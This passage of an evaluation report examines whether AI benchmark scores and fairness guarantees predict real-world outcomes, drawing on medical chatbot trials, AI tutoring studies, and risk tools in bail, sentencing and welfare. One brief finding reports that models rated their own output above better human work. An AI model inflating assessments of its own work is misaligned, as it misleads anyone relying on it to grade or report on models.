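The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial led by Andrew Bean at Oxford, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they had fallen ill at home. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions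 a patient should consider.

The team assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The team counted the named conditions as right if at least one was on the doctors' list.

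The team also gave the full scenarios straight to the models, much as a benchmark would.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
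| Person picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. About 43% of answers about the level of care were right, with no significant difference between the groups.

The second result matters more to a patient, because someone who goes straight to hospital with a bleed on the brain doesn't need to know what it is called. The chatbots left people with a poorer understanding of what might be wrong, but there is no clear sign that they led to worse decisions. They didn't improve decisions either, though a buyer who had seen only the 95% figure would have expected a large improvement.

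### Where the conversations lost the answer

Let M mean that the chatbot mentions a relevant condition, and R that the person's final answer includes one. Then

P(R) = P(M) P(R | M) + P(not M) P(R | not M)

Testing a model alone roughly measures P(M), the probability that it mentions a relevant condition, when it has every detail of the case. P(M) fell from about 95% in that setting to about 69% when real people used the model. P(R), the probability that a person's answer includes a relevant condition, was under 34.5%. So at most about half of the people whose model mentioned a relevant condition put it in their answer, even if nobody found one without the model's help. The drop from P(M) to P(R) was larger than the earlier drop in P(M), so more was lost after the model gave the right information than before.

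One reason is that the right suggestion usually came with wrong ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were relevant. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to see what happened before that point. In 16 of them, the person's opening message left out something the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. In another pair of conversations, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o recognised the emergency in that case but suggested that the other person lie down in a dark room, whereas a doctor would have asked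 how the headache began.

The models also made plain mistakes. One gave part of an American phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency line to a participant in a British study. But some users steered a chatbot back to the right answer, so interaction did not always make things worse.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

The Oxford team checked whether two kinds of benchmark could have predicted this. For one, they took 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a popular benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate, but MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The benchmark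 had only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain, so noise could explain some of the mismatch, but not a gap of 60 points.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) gives a reason for the failure, which it calls the preformulation gap. A benchmark question begins after somebody has noticed which symptoms matter and put them into words. Doctors normally do this by interviewing the patient, which is a large part of diagnosis. In an old study of 80 new outpatients, the doctor's opinion after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

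In the second kind of benchmark, GPT-4o played the patient. The team told it to act as someone with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three chatbots, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

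If the simulation had predicted real results well, scenarios that were ten points easier for simulated patients would also have been about ten points easier for real people. The actual difference was two to three points for the level of care and around zero for naming conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios, and a newer model might imitate confused patients better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt any benchmark, including ImpactBench, that relies on simulated users and has not been compared with real ones.

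### Trials with newer chatbots

Bean and colleagues at Oxford collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models have far more medical knowledge. They describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap. One of them says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

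The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a test in which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions. According to Pulse Today, a publication for British doctors, the product underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, for example by recommending that patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes see someone within 24 to 48 hours. The result is alarming, but no patients took part in the test, and OpenAI replied that it did not reflect how people typically use the product.

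*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) supports the company's point. It retested newer models on the same cases, both in the original exam-like form and rewritten as messages a patient might send, and found that the format affected how often models seemed to fail. A fixed test can therefore make a product look worse than it is in use, as may have happened with the meal planner in NIST's pilot.

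A true repeat would give newer models to ordinary people and compare them with people who have no chatbot. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a completed trial with 6,360 participants listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, comes closest. People read one of 48 short cases, guessed what was wrong, and then tried again with either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. The registry entry gives the design but no results. One weakness of the design is that it excludes chatbot users who finished in under six minutes but search users only if they finished in under three, so it may remove more of the careless people from the chatbot group.

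A much larger Google study of a different kind, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), offered a symptom chatbot to Fitbit app users, and 13,917 people completed a conversation about their own symptoms. Some got an ordinary chatbot that let them lead the discussion. Others got one of four versions that asked follow-up questions before listing possible diagnoses. Among people who later reported a diagnosis from a doctor or nurse, the versions that asked follow-up questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the ordinary one. Fixed questions from medical training worked about as well as questions the model chose.

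Doctors who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, although they might have done better if they had asked the questions themselves. So the study is good evidence that a chatbot can make up for the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial by asking for what people forget to say.

The SymptomAI study provides little evidence about the second loss, which occurs after a chatbot has mentioned a relevant condition. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford result largely to incomplete or garbled information from users, but the Oxford figures suggest that even more went wrong at this later stage. The study measured the accuracy of SymptomAI's list, but not whether people believed the right item on it or went to the right place for care. It also had no group without AI.

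Users' own reports are also an unreliable measure of whether a chatbot helped them. In the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, even though they had done no better than that group. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study of 802 adults, found no significant correlation between participants' ratings and clinicians' ratings.

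### AI in breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women shows AI working well in practice. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, and one radiologist read the lower-risk scans while two read the highest-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a report by the news service ecancer the same month.

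Finding more cancers at screening doesn't always help the women, because some tumours would never have caused harm. A better sign of benefit is the number of cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings, because these are often the ones that screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore provides strong evidence of better detection and weaker evidence of better health.

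The mammogram software did much better than the medical chatbots because its use involves few of the steps that failed in the Oxford trial. It receives a mammogram in the clinic, just as it does in a test set, so no patient has to decide what to tell it. Specialists use its output, and the organisers decided in advance what each score would lead to.

Expertise alone doesn't explain the success, though. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone in both cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin problems made 736 decisions before and after seeing a model's answer, which the researchers knew was sometimes wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall but sometimes made errors by following the model. The Swedish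 programme changed who read which scan as well as what the readers saw, which may be why it did better than just giving doctors an extra opinion.

### Three AI tutors

Three randomised trials from 2026 tested whether students learned more with AI, with different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) found a clear gain in mathematics. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found small gains in Tennessee, similar to those from the same learning website without AI. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered grades at an American university.

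| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Google's Gemini tutor | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | A tutor built into courses |
| Setting | Teachers led its use for eight weeks | 18 middle schools, where students seldom used it | Sections of the same course, across 30 instructors |
| Result | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations | Small gains, much like those without the AI tutor | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

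A standard deviation measures how spread out students' results are. If results follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move that student to about the 36th. In Sierra Leone, the gain was larger than students there typically make in a year.

The Tennessee result is the easiest to interpret. When a school offers a tool, the average effect is roughly the share of students who use it multiplied by the effect on those who do. A model's benchmark score does not predict how many students will use the tool. If one student in ten used a tutor and gained 0.3 standard deviations, the average gain would be 0.03, which few trials could detect.

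The other two results are harder to compare because the studies differed in so many ways. Teachers in Sierra Leone directed how students used the tutor. The university students may have let theirs do the work for them, though the drop in grades doesn't show that they did. Models were worst at avoiding this behaviour in ImpactBench. The students also differed in age and in what other help they had. A student with few books and a crowded classroom may gain more from a mediocre tutor than a student with office hours and a library gains from an excellent one. Google also tested its own product, so the result needs independent replication.

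The quality of the model may still matter, since none of the three trials compared a high-scoring model with a low-scoring one in the same classrooms. But the trials do show that results for AI tutors can range from a substantial gain to a substantial loss, so no single score could predict the result of AI tutoring in general. A school would learn more from a trial in a similar school, with similar supervision, than from the model's place on a leaderboard.

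### Equal scores and unequal work

Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in how well they do real work, even when users' behaviour isn't a factor. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six fully met the standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

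A benchmark with fixed answers would rarely catch the models' weaknesses. They kept their first attempt, recycled existing ideas and had trouble identifying which findings were important. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who uses a model to grade models.

This is one organisation's work, and a law firm or a software company might find a smaller gap, or one in the other direction. The result doesn't contradict the index, since two systems can tie overall and still differ at a particular job. But an employer who took the tie to mean that it didn't matter which system to buy would have been wrong at Epoch.

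### The sepsis alarm that worked less well elsewhere

A similar gap appeared in an older case that involved no conversation and no change in the task. Epic, which supplies medical records software to many American hospitals, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on more than 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5.

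At the threshold examined, the model raised an alarm for 18% of all hospital stays but missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Nurses would have had to answer many alarms, few of them for patients with sepsis.

Epic has since revised the model, so these figures don't describe the current version, but the episode is still a clear example of the portability trap. Critics can point out that hospitals relied on a score measured elsewhere, though defenders can answer that researchers exposed the problem with an ordinary accuracy test on local records, which cost much less than a randomised trial. Scores don't always fall sharply in a new population. SymptomAI's accuracy was 77.7% among Fitbit users and 72.6% when Breda and colleagues tried it on 1,509 people from a general survey panel, who had a noticeably different mix of illnesses.

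### Ranking, size of benefit and who benefits

The claim that scores rank models correctly is the best supported of the three, but most of the support comes from tests without users. Rankings hold up well on new test sets when the gaps between models are large. Almost no studies have tested whether they hold up when people use the models. In the Oxford trial, Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming conditions on its own and the most likely to mention a relevant one in conversation, but the differences in conversation were within the margin of error. A large gap in scores probably does carry over to conversations with users, since a chatbot that knows no medicine can't give good medical advice. For models as close as the two that Epoch compared, a buyer should treat the ranking as unknown.

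A trial could settle this by giving thousands of people the same app and tasks, with a different model behind the app for each group. It would need perhaps ten models with widely spread scores, since three models give only three pairs to compare. If 45% of users succeed with one model and 50% with another, researchers need about 1,600 users per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that size would be expensive for a university but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

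The evidence is mostly against the claim that scores forecast the size of a benefit. The benefit of a system is

benefit = result with the system − result without it

and an accuracy score measures neither term. The Oxford chatbots had excellent scores, but the people who did without them could read a good public health website. Where the alternative is worse, the same chatbot might be a real help. The mammography trial shows that a score can come closer when the system gets the same input in use as in testing and trained staff follow a set procedure. Even there, somebody had to run the trial to find out that the gain was seven cancers in every hundred and not two or fifteen.

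To test the claim properly, researchers would vary both the model and the setting. They could give some classes a stronger model and others a weaker one, have teachers lead its use in half of each group, and keep other classes without AI. If the stronger model helped more by a similar amount with and without teachers leading, there would be more reason to trust scores as forecasts. If the teachers made most of the difference, schools should spend their money on training them. Researchers could also publish a forecast based on benchmark scores before each trial, so that others could count how often the forecasts were right.

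The claim that scores predict who benefits has the least evidence. Disaggregated evaluation can show that a model makes more mistakes for one group, and that group will probably gain less. But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal benefit. In Sierra Leone, the stronger students gained most, and a tutor that was equally accurate for every child could have the same effect if stronger students asked better questions.

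Researchers could study this within the same trials by naming the groups in advance and checking whether gaps in scores match gaps in benefit, but the trials would usually need to be larger. Detecting a difference in benefit between two equally large groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an average benefit of the same size. A trial just big enough to show that a tutor works will therefore usually be too small to show whether it helps one group more than the other.

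## Do fairness guarantees hold once an institution adopts the tool?

Selbst and colleagues predicted that fairness guarantees for risk tools would often fail once courts used the tools, because judges might follow only some recommendations (the framing trap) or change their habits in response to the tool (the ripple effect trap). Economists and lawyers have since studied what judges in several American states did with risk scores.

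A tool can break its guarantee and still make decisions fairer than before, as in the example of the invented court. Let g be the largest gap between groups that the developer's guarantee allows, G₀ the gap in officials' decisions without the tool, and G₁ the gap with it. The guarantee fails if G₁ > g, but the tool has widened the gap only if G₁ > G₀. The gap isn't all that matters, though, since a court could close it by jailing more people from the group it used to favour.

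Under the tools used in Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin, two people with the same score and similar charges would get the same recommendation, whatever their race. This was weaker than a formal fairness guarantee, which the tools did not have. The studies show how much of that equal treatment remained after judges made their decisions.

### Kentucky's 2011 bail law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the twelve-question form in force from March 2011. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a past felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges saw the risk level but not the points.

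In June 2011 the state legislature required judges to consider the risk level and recommended that they set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. About 90% of cases fell into those two levels, and in the preceding months judges had set no money bail in only 32% of them. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by four.

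Megan Stevenson's article on the reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), draws on more than a million cases. The release rate for all defendants rose from 63% to 67%, but the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also increased. Stevenson compared Kentucky before and after the law, so other changes in the state could explain part of these results. A decade later, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Pretrial Bills in 2022 Kentucky General Assembly Are a Mixed Bag* (2022), judges released people without financial conditions in 40% of cases. That figure covers every risk level, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 32%, but it is far from what the legislature recommended.

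Judges elsewhere have been just as independent. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) cites several qualitative studies in which court staff had mixed opinions of risk scores and some used them much more than others.

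### Why a recommendation changed decisions

Kentucky's judges could already see the risk levels before June 2011, so the law mainly changed the advice they received. This let Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which got the new recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions to set no money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk cases, from a starting rate of 31%.

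A second comparison looks only at defendants near the cutoff. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. But they had already had an advantage of 6.5 points, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". The recommendation therefore seems to have added

12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points

to a rate of 16%, an increase of about 40%. Some of this could still come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made them look. In a newer version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases, and puts the effect of the recommendation alone at 30–40% for borderline cases.

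Albright's explanation is that, after June 2011, the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature when they released the wrong person. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have come back to court. Albright did not observe the judges' motives, but the explanation fits the numbers better than the idea that judges had learned something new about defendants. This ripple effect favoured defendants, whereas most of the examples in the paper on the traps are worrying.

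### How equal recommendations widened a racial gap

The 2024 version of Albright's paper also estimates the effect of the recommendation separately for white and Black defendants.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient bail before the law, all risk levels | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Estimated effect of the recommendation | +17.5 points | +9.4 points |

The two effects differ by about eight points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly seven points. Some gap would have appeared even if judges had followed the recommendations exactly, because more Black defendants had high scores. Albright estimates that gap at 3.3 points, compared with an actual gap of 9.3.

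Most of the racial difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants changed their practice less, not because individual judges took the advice for white defendants and ignored it for Black ones. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, three quarters of the difference disappeared and the rest was no longer statistically significant.

Two hypothetical judges show how this can happen.

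| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 950 | 600 |
| Black defendants | 50 | 400 |
| Lenient bail before the law, both races | 30% | 30% |
| Lenient bail after the law, both races | 50% | 34% |

Each judge treats Black and white defendants identically. But across the two courts, 679 of 1,550 white defendants now get lenient bail (43.8%), compared with 161 of 450 Black defendants (35.8%). A gap of eight points has opened where there was none. In general, a group's rate is

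Σ (share of the group's cases that judge j hears) × (judge j's rate of lenient bail)

so a state can become less equal without any judge becoming less fair. An auditor who checked the tool, or who visited one courtroom at a time, would miss this.

It isn't clear why the judges differed. They may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political protection in racially mixed counties. Rural judges may also have responded more for other reasons, since the link with race is no longer statistically significant once Albright controls for whether a county is rural. The 2025 version of the paper has no section on race, which is a reason to be slightly less confident in this result. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention itself after controlling for regional trends.

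If the estimates are right, the guarantee of equal treatment failed and the racial gap grew, yet Black defendants were also more likely to get lenient bail than before. Repealing the law to close the gap would have made them worse off. It would have been better to find out why some judges had hardly responded and try to persuade them.

### Virginia judges and young defendants

Overriding a tool can also protect people. In the early 2000s Virginia's courts began using two risk scores at sentencing, though judges kept the final say. One score was meant to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison, and the other allowed longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders.

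Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the risk score influenced judges' sentencing, although judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations of no jail. They compared nonviolent offenders on either side of the cutoff for that recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

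Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants covered by the policy with those who were not, before and after it began. For nonviolent offenders, the overall incarceration rate stayed the same, because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. If judges had learned something new from the scores about who was dangerous, reoffending should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

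Age is part of the reason. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened to people under 23 if judges had followed every recommendation.

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | With judges' discretion | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
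| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

The judges prevented most of the damage by departing from the tool. Selbst and colleagues had worried that a risk score would lead judges to neglect the other aims of sentencing, but many judges here still followed at least one, by treating young people as less to blame for their actions. However, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the study, reports that strict compliance with the tool would have put fewer people behind bars overall.

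The researchers found no statewide change in racial disparities, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Disparities grew in the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. This is very close to what Selbst and colleagues predicted. But the researchers selected these courts by how strongly judges responded to the tool, so this result is less secure than the statewide one.

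The sex-offender score shortened sentences on average, the opposite of its intended effect. The policy allowed judges to lengthen sentences for high-risk offenders but did not recommend shorter ones for anyone else. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover for leniency, much as Albright later argued about Kentucky.

Compared with judges working alone, the nonviolent tool made the public no safer, kept no more people out of jail and left young defendants somewhat worse off. Of the American cases here, it has the strongest evidence of harm, though any harm was much smaller than it would have been if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations.

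### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Kentucky and Virginia studies have to infer what judges would have done without the tool, but Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this with an experiment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who conduct first hearings, the prosecution and the defence received a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) report in a randomly chosen half of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that the assignment relied on case numbers that a court employee gave out in sequence. Each report combined the PSA's scores with the county's own rules to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying. Commissioners could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

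Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. The change was clear for people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity.

| Decision | With the PSA | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
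| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

However, these decisions made no detectable difference to any of the outcomes the county had hoped to improve. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either, for better or worse.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. That would be a portability problem, since the tool's developers had built it from cases in hundreds of other places. The other explanation is that bail itself has little effect. The researchers estimate that the type of bail affects whether a defendant comes to court and stays out of trouble for only about 5% of defendants. In that case,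 even perfect predictions would do little good, and the tool would be an example of the solutionism trap. A county might get more from text-message reminders or bus passes.

A later analysis of the same trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compares decisions made by the judge alone, by the judge with the PSA, and by the PSA alone. It finds that the recommendations did not make judges' decisions more accurate and that following the PSA alone would have been worse. This counts against the assumption that a tool fails to deliver its benefits only because people don't follow its recommendations.

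The trial was limited to a single county. The same commissioners heard cases with and without the PSA, so they may have learned its logic and applied it even in cases without it, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate extra judges with various biases, and examines how much these biases could change a trial's estimated effect. The simulations show that a trial's design matters, but they don't show that this one went wrong.

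The county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that from January 3, 2020, the Dane County court would get a PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The county made this decision about four years before the final results came out.

*Triage Score* (2026) uses a new randomised trial of the PSA in Utah to compare the same three ways of deciding. It also proposes scores based on what would happen under each decision a judge could make. Unlike an ordinary risk score, such a score could separate people whom bail would bring back to court from those who would miss it anyway. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (2025) finds that after a large Texas county adopted a risk score, judges released more people without money bail and pretrial detention fell. Such tools may therefore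 help in some places, despite the disappointing results in Kentucky and Wisconsin.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

The Amsterdam case comes closer to testing a fairness guarantee, because the city measured bias in its model and adjusted the model before using it. Guo, Geiger and Braun reported the case in June 2025 in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

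The city wanted a fairer and more accurate way to decide which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud, a choice caseworkers had been making. The new model, Smart Check, learned from past investigations and gave each application a risk score. City staff left out obviously sensitive facts such as nationality and gender, and chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect.

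When the team tested the model on old cases, it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The team then reweighted the training examples, and the disparity shrank. This was careful work by the standards of fairness research.

The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, still opposed the project. Its members objected to the city treating applicants as suspects, and no adjustment to the training data could address that objection. The city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023.

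In the pilot, bias returned in a different form, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The model also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city dropped the model before the end of the year.

The guarantee failed when the fairness correction, which had worked on old data, did not carry over to new applicants. Hutchinson and colleagues would class this as a problem of test data validity, and it also resembles the portability trap. The framing trap does not explain the failure, because the disparity was already in the model's flags before any official could adjust or ignore them. Chance may have contributed too, since a short pilot produces few wrongly flagged people in each group. The case also provides little evidence about ripple effects, because the pilot ended before caseworkers or applicants had much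 time to adapt.

The case illustrates the formalism and solutionism traps much better. The developers took fairness to mean similar rates of wrongful suspicion between groups, while the council asked whether the city should be suspicious of its poorest residents at all. They would still have disagreed if the pilot had met every target.

Those who favour measurement can also cite this case. Measurement revealed both the original bias and the new one, and the pilot gave the city a reason to stop that even the project's supporters could accept. Without the pilot, the city might have rolled out a model that looked fair on paper. A critic may reply that the council had already given the right advice, at no cost, before the pilot began. But the council did not predict that the model would wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

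When the city stopped the model, the decision went back to caseworkers. The city can find out whether this was fairer only by testing caseworkers' decisions the same way it tested the model, to see how often they wrongly flag people from each group. The city has good reason not to spend more money on a biased model that performs no better than caseworkers, but the model's results don't show that the caseworkers were unbiased.

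### What evidence would settle the question

These cases support the prediction that equal treatment in a tool's output often doesn't carry over to people's lives. They offer much less evidence that adopting a tool usually leaves people worse off. The measured effects include a small harm to young people in Virginia, no detectable effect in Dane County, and more lenient bail for both races in Kentucky. There are too few cases to say which effect is typical, and researchers tend to study places that keep good records.

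In a better test, the developer or the county would commit in advance to a maximum acceptable gap in release decisions, and the court would record its decisions for a year or two before adopting the tool. Researchers would then know g and G₀ before they measured G₁.

They should also randomise whole courthouses where they can, so that judges don't apply what they learn from the tool to cases without it. One group would get no tool, another risk levels only, and a third risk levels with recommendations. If Albright is right about political cover, the third group should become more lenient than the second even though its judges have the same information. The trial would need dozens of courthouses, including some with many Black defendants and some with few, because the Kentucky gap came mainly from differences between judges. It should run for several years, since judges in both Kentucky and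 Virginia followed the tool less over time.

Judges would need to give a reason each time they overruled a recommendation, because an override rate of 50% could reflect mercy towards teenagers or prejudice against Black defendants, and a county would want to encourage one and stop the other. Written reasons can be insincere, so researchers should also compare overrides for defendants of different races with the same score and similar charges.

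Researchers can't see whether defendants whom judges jail against the tool's advice would have returned to court. They can partly get around this by comparing strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases at random. Some of the defendants whom strict judges jail will resemble defendants whom lenient judges release, and court records show whether the released defendants returned.

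## Can social context and fairness be written into mathematics?

A county that promises to keep the racial gap in its bail decisions under some limit has to say which gap it means. It could compare how often judges release people from each group, or how often they jail people who would have stayed out of trouble. A dispute over COMPAS, a criminal risk score, led researchers to prove that no tool can close all such gaps at once, except in special cases. Some critics conclude that we should not look for fairness in formulas. Many modellers have responded by including more of the social context in their equations.

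### ProPublica against Northpointe

The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, then searched public records to see who faced a new charge within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
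|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher COMPAS score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

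Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected this. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, objects that the reporters chose statistics that ignore the groups' different base rates. Northpointe preferred to compare positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend, which was similar for both groups. The two sides also argued about the data, and ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denies that the reporters manipulated the sample to make the score look less accurate. But the main disagreement did not depend on the sample, since anyone can calculate both sides' preferred figures from the table above.

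### Why the error rates differed

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings were connected. The proof uses four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate, the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags.

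In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every reoffender it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups, but the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Then

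FPR in group A = (0.5/0.5) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 40%

FPR in group B = (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 ≈ 17%

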